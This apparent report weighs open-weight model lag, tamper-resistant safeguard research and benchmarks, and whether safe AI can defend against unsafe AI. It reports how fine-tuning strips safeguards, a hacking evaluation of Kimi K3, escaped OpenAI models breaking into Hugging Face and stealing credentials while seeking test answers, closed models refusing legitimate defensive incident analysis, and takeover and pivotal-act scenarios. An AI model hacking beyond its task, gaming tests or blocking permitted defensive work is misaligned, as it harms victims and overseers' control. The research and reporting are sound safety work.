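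It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's range for most of 2025 was six to ten months, so by that measure the lag has shrunk. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. However, Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. Epoch's general estimate of the lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Four to seven months is a reasonable working estimate for late 2026, with shorter gaps just after a strong open release.

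### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 through its own service on July 16, 2026, and published the weights later that month. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open model yet. Raschka measured it as 95 days behind the closed frontier when the weights came out. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi put the lag at no less than four months, and more likely six, because he expected the model to do better on benchmarks than in practical use.

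The British and American testing bodies jointly examined K3's hacking abilities before its weights were published. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, released a month earlier. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. In a separate test of 41 flaws in browser software, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average.

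These results suggest that K3 could attack a small, poorly defended network by itself if somebody gave it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it provides little evidence of how K3 would perform against well-protected companies.

In these tests, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. K3 may therefore be more useful for hacking to a criminal with an ordinary account, even though it lags the American models by several months in raw ability.

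### What a lag of a few months is worth

If open models are *k* months behind, a closed developer's safeguards protect the world from a capability for about *k* months. After that, anyone with suitable hardware can run an open model with the same capability and no safeguards. Removing an open model's own safeguards adds little time. The creator of the program in the Financial Times investigation said he had altered Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

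Suppose that unguarded copies of some capability create a 1% chance of catastrophe each month, an invented figure. If the copies are available from the start, the chance of catastrophe over five years is 45%. If they appear six months later, leaving 54 months of exposure, the chance falls only to 42%. If people use those six months to prepare and halve the monthly risk, it falls to 24%.

AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have an equivalent model. Defenders also have to deliver the repairs to users quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists this study alongside its estimates of the lag.

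If open models stay a fixed number of months behind closed ones while AI improves exponentially, the difference in ability also grows. Lyptus found that the length of hacking task AI can complete doubles every 5.7 months, and that open models are 5.7 months behind. The best open models could therefore handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones. The difference would be an hour and a half when closed models can handle three-hour tasks, and fifteen hours when they can handle thirty-hour tasks. The models that anyone can download would also keep becoming more capable.

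The protection lasts longer against people with less money. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.4 terabytes, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, and running it requires a server with many specialised processors. Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer match the frontier within a year. An individual might therefore have to wait months longer than a company or a government to run an equally capable model. But size is no obstacle if somebody with a large enough server removes the model's refusals and rents out access.

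A shared solution could shorten the lag between closed and open models. If using it delayed each closed model by three months, and open developers went ahead without it, a four-month lag would shrink to one. Some open developers appear to train their models on the outputs of closed ones, which is called distillation, so the delay might slow them too, to the extent that they depend on distillation. White House officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, and thezvi thinks distillation explains part of K3's performance, though nowhere near all of it.

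## Safeguards designed to survive release

Ordinary refusal training is easy to undo because it leaves most of what a model knows intact. A developer that wants to publish weights could try to make refusals harder to remove, avoid teaching the model dangerous material, or confine that material to parts of the model that it leaves out of the release. Researchers judge these methods by their tamper resistance, meaning how much effort it takes to undo the safeguard once somebody has the weights.

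### Training against a simulated attacker

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). At the time, some researchers thought safeguards on open-weight models could not be made tamper-resistant.

TAR starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. The developer then repeats two steps. In the inner loop, the developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful material. In the outer loop, the developer measures how dangerous the copy has become and adjusts the original so that the same attack would be less effective.

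The inner loop is ordinary training. It begins with the released weights θ and takes *k* small steps, each of which reduces the attacker's own error. The result is A(θ), the weights after the attack. The outer loop looks for the θ that minimises

a × E[T(A(θ); D)] + b × R(θ; G)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The weights the developer will publish |
| A(θ) | The weights after a simulated attack |
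| D | Test material on the dangerous subject |
| T | A penalty that is high when the altered model is unsafe on D |
| E | The average over attacks drawn at random from a prepared set |
| G | Harmless general material |
| R | A penalty for getting worse at G |
| a, b | How much the developer cares about each penalty |

R measures the model's errors in predicting ordinary text, plus how far its internal activity has drifted since this training began. Without R, the developer could get excellent tamper resistance by replacing the model's weights with random numbers, which would also make the model useless.

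Calculating exactly how a small change in the original weights θ affects the result of a long attack would take a lot of computation. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore treat the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights. They work out which change would make the attacked copy safer and apply that change to the original.

The choice of T mattered a great deal. When the researchers rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors large, it learned to produce huge errors in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then quickly recovered. Rewarding the altered copy for being uncertain, so that it spread its guesses over many possible answers, worked better. With this choice of T, the model eventually resisted throughout the simulated attack.

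The team then tried up to 26 attacks, many of which it had not used in training, and reported that the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Earlier safeguards had failed after a handful of steps.

### How well the defences hold

Other researchers have had less success with defences of this kind. Casper and colleagues report that testers have consistently undone the best methods within dozens of steps. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *TamperBench* that defences withstand at most several hundred steps in independent tests, although papers that propose defences often claim thousands or tens of thousands.

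Part of the difficulty is that each team chose its own attacks and its own measure of success. TamperBench, the study behind the University of Waterloo's finding about 21 open models, puts every model through the same nine kinds of tampering and searches for the settings that do the most damage. It scores answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 is fully compliant, specific and convincing. An attack counts only if the model keeps at least 90% of its previous score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, so that a model isn't rated as dangerous when the attack has only made it less capable. When the researchers dropped this condition, one model's accuracy on that test fell from 59% to 18%.

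All 21 models, including five with special defences, scored above 0.74 for harmfulness after at least one attack. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any tampering it also cut the model's score on the general test from about 0.45 to about 0.18. Answers in the wrong format account for 0.08 of that 0.27 drop, and wrong answers account for the rest. Few developers would accept such a large loss of performance for so little protection.

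Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, and none withstood attacks at full strength. Some helped against much weaker attacks. At best, a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. After benign fine-tuning, another defended model's harmfulness was 0.26 instead of 0.35. Such defences might therefore stop honest users from accidentally damaging a safeguard, which would be valuable for a control method that most users did not want to remove. Most of the models tested had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but early experiments on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

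*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) argues that earlier methods trained against attacks that were too short. Simulating longer attacks takes a lot of compute, so the paper's method, PATCHER, calculates how far a long attack moves the weights and reuses that result for many rounds of defensive training. In the main comparison, the PATCHER model complied with 18% of harmful requests on one benchmark after the attack, compared with 56% for a model with standard fine-tuning. When the attacker used a different set of harmful examples, the figures were 71% and 76%. The TAR models did worse than the standard ones in both cases, at 91% and 97%. PATCHER is an improvement, but its protection seems to depend heavily on which data the attacker has.

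### Leaving the knowledge out

TAR and its successors are mostly meant to block access to abilities that the model still has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model resists tampering better if it never learns the dangerous material.

They used a two-stage filter. An AI model first compiled a list of key terms from about 24,000 biology documents. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of those terms and were kept without further checks. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then choose which of the remaining documents to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

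The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text), with and without filtering, and tested them on questions about biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On a harder format that did not show the options together, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they matched the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

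The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant text. The models substantially resisted this through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless data did not bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid one of the leading alternative defences.

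O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount". Each attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle. The biology material they used comes from a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

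The result may not carry over to frontier models. The models tested were small and, by design, much weaker than their contemporaries. A partial filter may also achieve little, as OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) showed that recovery can be fast even when a model lacks the information, and that the measured advantage of the *Deep Ignorance* models can vanish. Their experiments were much shorter than 10,000 steps, so they don't show how the models compare over a long attack. But developers can no longer cite a filtered dataset as proof that a model will resist tampering.

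### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people who need it. Developing a vaccine requires much of the same virology as developing a weapon. An AI developer could sell an unfiltered model to trusted laboratories and publish a filtered one, but it would have to train both.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get both from a single training run. Most of the team works at the research company AE Studio, and two members are at Anthropic. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to each layer of a neural network, one for each sensitive subject. The rest of the network is the core. If *h* is the signal that enters one of these layers, the layer produces

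core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

where each *m* is 1 if that module is in place and 0 if it is not.

When the model trains on virology text, both the core and the virology module process it. Training always updates the module but only sometimes updates the core, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. When the model trains on general text, training updates the core and occasionally switches on a module at random, so that the core learns to work with or without it. The developer can later remove the virology knowledge by deleting the module.

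Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. GRAM removed selected abilities and kept the others about as well as separate filtered models did. It also stayed close to filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With both methods, the gap between the full model and the restricted one grew with model size, which is encouraging for larger systems.

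GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing, as they often would be in practice. With half of the data unlabelled, the GRAM model predicted text on a removed subject as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, compared with 85% for filtering. The researchers think that once a module has specialised in a subject, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that module too. Still, a model that predicts virology papers this well retains considerable knowledge of the subject, though some of its skill is just general command of scientific English.

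The evidence on tampering is more limited. GRAM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, and much better than a method that tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. But the simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect a larger effort to recover part of the ability even from filtered models.

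Training with GRAM takes a fifth as much compute as filtering for a developer that wants five versions of a model. A developer that wants a full private version and a restricted public one would save about half, and one that wants only the public version would save nothing. The method may also fail when a dangerous subject overlaps too much with a useful one. Nobody has tried it at frontier scale, and the team does not know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, which pass each piece of text through only some of their parts.

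### What other people can put back

A model can use knowledge it never learned if somebody gives it the relevant text. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models did well. They point out that anyone who can find the passage could also read it without a model. That limits the danger, though a capable model might connect and apply scattered sources better than a novice could. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous subjects, made the models much worse at using the passages. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

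Other AI models can also supply the missing knowledge. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) cites evidence that even the outputs of models with safeguards may help train harmful abilities into another model. Filtering therefore limits a model's knowledge only to the extent that the tools and texts around it don't provide what was removed.

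Resistance is best understood as a cost, and the cost falls over time. If removing a safeguard takes $C of computing today and the price of computing halves every *h* years, the cost after *t* years is

C × 2^(−t/h)

If, hypothetically, removing a safeguard cost $1 million and that cost halved every two years, it would be about $31,000 after ten years. The safeguard in copies that people already have would not get stronger in the meantime. Expert-made data may not get cheaper as quickly as computing, unless AI systems learn to produce it.

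Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that once somebody has made a harmful version of a model, others can pass it on to large numbers of users. If a safeguard cost $1 million to remove, almost nobody would remove it themselves, but if one wealthy group did so and shared the altered copy, anyone could download it.

The cost of training a model also limits what any such defence can achieve. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that an attacker will not spend a large fraction of that cost, because for that much money the attacker could train its own model without safeguards. Frontier models are so expensive to train that a defence anywhere near this limit would be extremely useful, but no published defence has come close. A defence that held for a year would add a year to the few months that defenders now have before a dangerous ability becomes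 available without restrictions.

### Knowledge and goals

Filtering training data works much better against some dangers than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works on scientific knowledge because precise facts come from a small share of the training documents. Tendencies such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests do not require precise knowledge, so removing a few documents may not prevent them. Two other teams filtered toxic and harmful text out of the training data and then gave their models ordinary safety training. Some of these models were easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data, perhaps because a model needs some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it.

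This seriously limits a shared solution to the control problem, which is largely about an AI's goals. A developer can't give a model good goals by leaving something out, as it can with virology. Many of the abilities a rogue AI would rely on, including planning, programming and persuasion, are also ones customers pay for.

Developers might be able to remove some unwanted behaviours the way GRAM removes knowledge. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same underlying technique to behaviour that models learn in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in training on examples. If this worked for deception or power-seeking, a developer could publish a better-behaved model. But people with the weights could still train the behaviour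 back in, deliberately or by rewarding the wrong things.

Tamper-resistant training could in principle also protect good goals, because the penalty T can represent anything the developer can test. But the test would have to be reliable. If the altered model hid its aims, it would score well on T while being dangerous, and the outer loop would not correct it.

### Whether developers use them

These methods work only if the developer who publishes the weights chooses to use them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, checks for this in its regular comparison of AI companies. In its 2025 assessment, seven of the eight companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) had published the weights of at least one model, and the institute recorded "No tamper-resistant safeguards" for all seven. Anthropic, the eighth,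 had published no weights.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, using evidence up to June 3, 2026, and makes the same finding for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and the French company Mistral. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had published their frontier models, while Meta, xAI and Alibaba had published only older or weaker ones. The wording no longer appears in the entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the index does not credit them with tamper-resistant safeguards either.

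These entries rest mainly on what companies disclose. They are also fairly coarse: the 2025 assessment gave gpt-oss the same label as models with no known filtering, although OpenAI had filtered some of its training data. Moonshot, which the index does not cover, later filtered the data for Kimi K3.1 Pro too. A few developers therefore leave dangerous knowledge out voluntarily, and they are most likely to do it by filtering, because it costs little and seems to do little harm to a model's other abilities. Casper and colleagues stress that tamper-resistant training must do as little harm as filtering does if safer models are to compete.

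*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, found that safety practices differ widely between developers of open models and that there are no commonly adopted standards. Tse and colleagues have since tried to provide some guidance with a framework published in November 2026. It recommends tamper-resistant fine-tuning, among other measures, and is a joint effort by Concordia AI and Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 model refused none of SaferAI's dangerous tasks. Z.ai's involvement is a hopeful sign, but the framework is voluntary, and a developer can endorse a measure without applying it to its next model.

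The framework leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. This is reasonable while nobody has a reliable control method, because open and closed models then have much the same weakness. But if a shared solution existed and fine-tuning could remove it, open models altered in this way would lose protection that closed models kept.

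Partial adoption is especially weak protection against people looking for a model to misuse, because they can choose which one to download. Suppose ten developers publish equally capable models, and nine use a defence that costs $1 million to remove. If the tenth model's safeguards cost $100 to remove, an attacker can get an equally capable model without safeguards for $100.

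## Whether safe AI systems can protect against unsafe ones

Someone who downloads the least protected model still has to succeed in doing harm with it, and other people's safe AI systems might prevent that. This is the best reason to think that not every developer needs to adopt the shared solution. Careful developers with capable systems they can trust could use them to repair software, detect attacks, develop medicines and find dangerous projects. This work would benefit everyone, including people who had never heard of the shared solution.

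The earlier examples set *d*, the chance that safe systems stop a non-adopter's AI in time, at zero. A non-adopter that starts using the solution lowers its risk from *p* to *q*, while defence by others lowers it to p × (1 − d). The two are equally good when

d = 1 − q/p

which is 0.9 with the earlier figures of 5% and 0.5%. For eight adopters and two non-adopters, the total risk is then:

| Chance *d* that defence works | Total risk |
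|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3% |
| 0.25 | 11.0% |
| 0.5 | 8.7% |
| 0.9 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 3.9% |

The last 3.9% comes from accidents by the adopters themselves.

### Racing through a minefield

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, compares AI development to a race through a minefield where one mine could endanger every racer. A careful developer that runs too fast may set one off. If it runs too slowly, someone less careful gets ahead and may do the same. Karnofsky hopes careful actors will always have enough combined power to contain the careless ones, either by keeping dangerous systems out of use or by stopping them from causing a catastrophe.

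He therefore wants careful developers to hold a system back until they are confident it is safe, and then deploy it urgently. If defenders' AI has already repaired most security holes, an equally capable rogue AI will find fewer to exploit. It will also have more trouble making money or gaining allies if it competes with safe systems that are just as capable. Governments could use safe AI to look for dangerous projects, and researchers could use it to improve the safety methods themselves.

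Safe AI systems could protect against unsafe ones without any single system being unbeatable, because careful actors may have far more resources. Suppose safety measures make each system 20% less effective, but careful actors run 90% of the world's AI computing. If effectiveness simply adds up, their total is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, compared with 0.1 for careless actors, an advantage of about seven to one.

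In the US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a group of experts observes that defenders must protect everything all the time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. If defenders stop 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an AI that makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of getting through. To have a 90% chance of stopping all hundred, defenders would have to stop about 99.9% of attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since a failed one can alert the defender, but the attacker can also learn from it.

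Karnofsky does not expect containment to happen by itself. He thinks the situation would be nerve-wracking even if safety added only about 10% to the work of building a system, because so many developers might skip the extra work.

### An aligned leader that enforces a halt

Careful actors could also use safe AI to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous system. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd calls such a decisive step a pivotal act and considers whether the first group with an obedient AGI would take it.

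He initially thought it probably wouldn't. Unless progress is very sudden, an early AGI would have to use fairly ordinary methods, such as hacking rival projects to sabotage them and then monitoring the world for new ones. The attempt could fail or escalate into a nuclear war. The people in charge might also lack the nerve to try. A government would be more likely to try, but also more likely to start a war by doing so.

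If nobody acts, more and more groups will acquire self-improving AGI. Any of them could order its AGI to hide, build robotic factories, become more intelligent and attack when ready. Herd thinks the first to attack would probably win, since setting off an explosion by surprise is easier than preventing one. Better network security wouldn't help much against an AI that prepared somewhere out of reach.

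One commenter found a tension in this argument, because if the first attack can win, an early halt should be feasible too. Both require the same abilities, including the ability to keep new rivals from appearing. Herd replied that a halt could succeed but still be bloody, so decent people would put it off and someone more ruthless would go first. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes his pessimism depend on who gets AGI and how they behave, which is even harder to predict than the technology.

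The discussion changed his forecast, and he now expects the first groups with AGI to attempt a halt before AGI spreads, even if this is risky. He hopes they will declare a global moratorium, share the benefits widely to win other governments' support, and use their AGI to enforce the ban with as little force as possible.

Herd thinks the world could survive for a while, but not indefinitely, with a handful of governments controlling such systems, much as it has survived with nine nuclear powers. If five holders each had a 0.5% chance per year of striking first (an invented figure), the chance of a first strike within fifty years would be 71%. With fifty holders, the chance would reach 71% in five years.

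All this is speculation about systems that nobody has built. Herd also cites Eli Tyre's more systematic version, in which a pre-emptive halt would be necessary only if the decisive form of attack favoured either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and somebody could develop and use it cheaply or quietly. Otherwise, ordinary defence might be enough.

### The second system problem

In *The second system problem*, the blogger dynomight imagines that a careful person builds an AI that would never hurt anyone, and a careless neighbour then builds another that kills everybody. The first AI's good behaviour does nothing to prevent this unless that AI can also protect people from the second.

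Many ways of making an AI safe would also make it worse at protecting against unsafe ones. If its abilities are limited, a more capable AI will outsmart it. If it only follows orders, it will lose to one that pursues goals on its own. An "oracle" that only answers questions couldn't win even a computer game against an AI that acts. An AI confined to a box can't stop another from stealing nuclear launch codes.

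The guardian would therefore need great freedom and power, perhaps including control of weapons and permission to release a counter-virus during an epidemic. Even then, it would lose to an unrestricted AI if the safety method had made it slower or less intelligent. In dynomight's view, that leaves three hopes: the guardian could forbid anyone else to build new AI, it could be so far ahead that nobody ever catches up, or safety might turn out not to reduce effectiveness at all.

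Forbidding new AI faces the difficulties Herd describes, and it gives enormous power to whoever controls the guardian. A ban would also come too late for dangerous models that people had already downloaded, unless the guardian searched private computers.

There is little sign of a permanent lead so far. Open models trail the best closed ones by months. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in July 2026 that distillation can bring China's best models within a few months of America's. Nobody knows whether a lead would grow very quickly once AI does most AI research, or whether the leading developer would be a careful one.

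A shared solution could do most to fulfil the hope that making AI safe won't make it less effective. The best safe AI can at most be as effective as the best AI overall, because the overall comparison includes safe systems. Some current safety techniques barely affect performance, but the methods that seem likely to work on very capable systems tend to reduce it more.

The argument is weaker for defences that people prepare in advance. A safe system can find software flaws even if it is limited, obedient and confined to a laboratory, and attackers can't exploit a flaw once someone has fixed it. The safe system only has to outwit an unsafe one when the two meet directly. How much safe AI can protect people therefore depends on how much of the defence they can complete before an attack.

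### The Hugging Face break-in

The attack on Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI models in July 2026 showed how safeguards can hinder a defender. OpenAI had switched off the models' own safeguards to test their hacking ability, and the models were looking for the test's answers. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the attack lasted from July 9 to 13 and involved 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The models still stole credentials and copied three partial sets of answers to a different test, according to *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (Help Net Security, 2026).

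AI-assisted monitoring alerted Hugging Face to the intrusion. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff then wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried closed models, but the analysis required submitting real attack commands, and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. The team switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model on the company's own computers also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had stopped the attack and begun its investigation before the two companies made contact.

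David Sacks concluded that "The guardrails actually impaired defensive security", according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia used the case to promote an alliance for open security tools. Amodei replied to the July open letter that, in some fields, open access seemed at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones, so both have a commercial interest in the answer. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, recommended that defenders keep a capable model ready on their own machines, but wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

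Closed developers could also solve much of this problem by checking who the user is. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic already had special access programmes for defenders. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for vetted security teams. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 test tasks:

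| Access | Tasks that safeguards blocked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 |
| "Defense Access", which covers incident response | 46 |
| "Red Team Access", which adds authorised attacks | 0 |

With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as with no safeguards. Safety measures then didn't hinder the defender, but only because Anthropic relied on its check of the customer instead of restricting the model. The results don't show how well the middle level would serve a company in Hugging Face's position, since blocking some of the tasks may be correct.

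The break-in is encouraging about *d* in one respect, because Hugging Face contained an attack by some of the best models and investigated it with a model several months behind them. But the attackers had already got in by then, and they were fairly cautious. Whenever they issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. An AI trying to cause damage could have done a lot in four days.

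### Finding flaws and fixing them

The offence-defence balance describes whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more. Safe AI can help defenders most in computer security, because a software company can write a fix once and send it to millions of machines.

Companies are already using AI to help fix security flaws on a large scale. Microsoft shipped about 100 security fixes a month in 2025 and a total of more than 5,100 in 2026 up to mid-November, a rise that Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) credits to AI tools. Of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, only about 200 were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. That list leaves out attacks nobody has noticed, but it suggests that most flaws never cause harm.

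Attackers have also become faster. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a system Google found on a criminal's unsecured server. The system compares a program's code before and after a fix to find the flaw, then writes and launches an attack without human help. Google also counted 22 attacks on flaws that had no fix yet in August 2026, up from an average of 8 a month in 2025. For now, attack tools of this kind are easy to notice because they favor speed over stealth.

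The National Academies' experts think AI will probably favour attackers in the near term, because finding a flaw and writing an attack are easy to automate, whereas defenders have to coordinate repairs across many systems and organisations. In the longer term, they think defenders could gain an advantage that attackers would struggle to copy, because defenders can see inside their own systems and have AI check them continuously. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), writing for Google, similarly forecasts a "critical window of risk" before code becomes harder to attack. If they are right, *d* will be lowest in the next few years and may rise later.

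### What a lead has to cover

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes an attempt to use the release lag to prepare. In April 2026 the company gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws, and in June it extended the project to about 150 more. The partners found at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July.

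Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone has confirmed it, told the people who maintain the software, written a fix and persuaded users to install it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count for the open-source software that it scans itself. These were the figures on November 2:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
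| Fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. That share should rise, since fixes take time and many of the reports are recent. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, cites a lower count of 217 by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. By either count, people are the bottleneck. Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report, and it has confirmed many that it has not yet reported. AI could write more of the fixes, but The Hacker News warns that these can introduce new flaws. In *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, IAPS warns that faster discovery could create a widespread risk if repairs don't keep up.

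The usual delay before publishing a flaw is also poorly suited to a lead of a few months. Anthropic explains that researchers conventionally publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner. A flaw discovered in the second month of a four-month lead may still be secret and unrepaired when open models catch up. Other people may also find it sooner. The team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, told users that researchers keep independently finding flaws that AI has already found. The team now releases fixes more often instead of saving them up.

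Users then have to install the fix. If half of those still unprotected do so every two weeks (an invented figure), 82% are still exposed after four days and 11% after 45 days. An attack can come as soon as four days after disclosure. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that a campaign in August 2026 began four days after the disclosure of two flaws in PaperCut print servers and hit hundreds of organisations.

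A lead therefore helps defenders most when they can repair and update quickly. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* recommends using AI both to strengthen systems beforehand and to speed up detection and response, which would help organisations that can't install every fix in time.

### Biology

Software companies can copy a fix instantly, but somebody has to manufacture and deliver every dose of a vaccine. Amodei worries that very capable models may let people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to accelerate Covid-19 vaccines.

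A release lag of four to seven months would cover only a small part of that time. An outbreak that started with 100 cases and doubled every week would reach more than 100 million cases after twenty weeks. AI might design a vaccine in days, but the vaccine would still need to be tested, manufactured and distributed. Defenders would have to start preparing before the dangerous capability existed, without knowing which virus to expect.

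Other defences could work sooner. A reader who replied to dynomight recommended much more work on tracking and limiting new pathogens, arguing that nobody can prevent all harmful AI in the long run. Better detection, protective equipment and clean indoor air would help against many diseases, whatever their origin. But an intelligent attacker could adapt. Dynomight imagines humanity splitting into isolated groups of five million people, at enormous cost, and an AI responding by designing a virus that birds can carry.

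Amodei's view is a forecast by the head of an AI company, and there has been no real attack to test it against. He thinks rigorous testing of models should settle the question. Testing could measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how quickly the world could respond.

### How high *d* might be

Nobody has measured *d*, so the ranges below are rough judgments. The evidence on hacking covers break-ins, which are far less serious than catastrophes, and there is almost no evidence on the other routes. For each route, the last column shows the total risk for eight adopters and two non-adopters if all the danger from the non-adopters came by that route.

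| Route to catastrophe | Plausible *d* | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking by an AI months behind the defenders' | 0.5 to 0.9 | 8.7% to 4.9% |
| Hacking by an AI as good as the defenders' | 0.2 to 0.6 | 11.5% to 7.7% |
| Engineered pandemic | 0 to 0.3 | 13.3% to 10.5% |
| An AI that secretly improves itself | Anything from 0 to 1 | 13.3% to 3.9% |

Only the most optimistic figure for hacking reaches 0.9, the level at which defence could replace universal adoption. For self-improving AI, protection depends on whether the first attack would succeed, as Herd fears, or safe systems with far more resources would notice and stop it, as Karnofsky hopes, and current evidence doesn't settle which.

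The average is misleading if attackers can choose between these routes. Suppose *d* is 0.7 for hacking and 0.1 for biology, and half of the danger comes from each. The average is then 0.4 and the total risk is 9.6%. If every attacker chose biology, the total would be 12.4%, and further improvements in computer security would not reduce it. Many attackers lack the skill to choose freely, but a highly capable rogue AI would probably have it.

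## What governance and enforcement could add

Some strategists conclude that a technical solution needs laws, bargains or enforcement behind it. Total risk cannot fall below the risk from developers who refuse the solution, which was 9.75% in the example with two non-adopters out of ten. Improving the solution does not lower this minimum, because those developers are not using it. Lowering it requires changing what they choose or what they are able to do. A cheaper method would win some of them over, so the argument applies only to developers who would refuse even the cheapest version researchers could realistically produce.

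### Safe enough to release

A safety method can also backfire when developers do use it. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which a partly effective method makes a model safe enough for the developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for everyone else.

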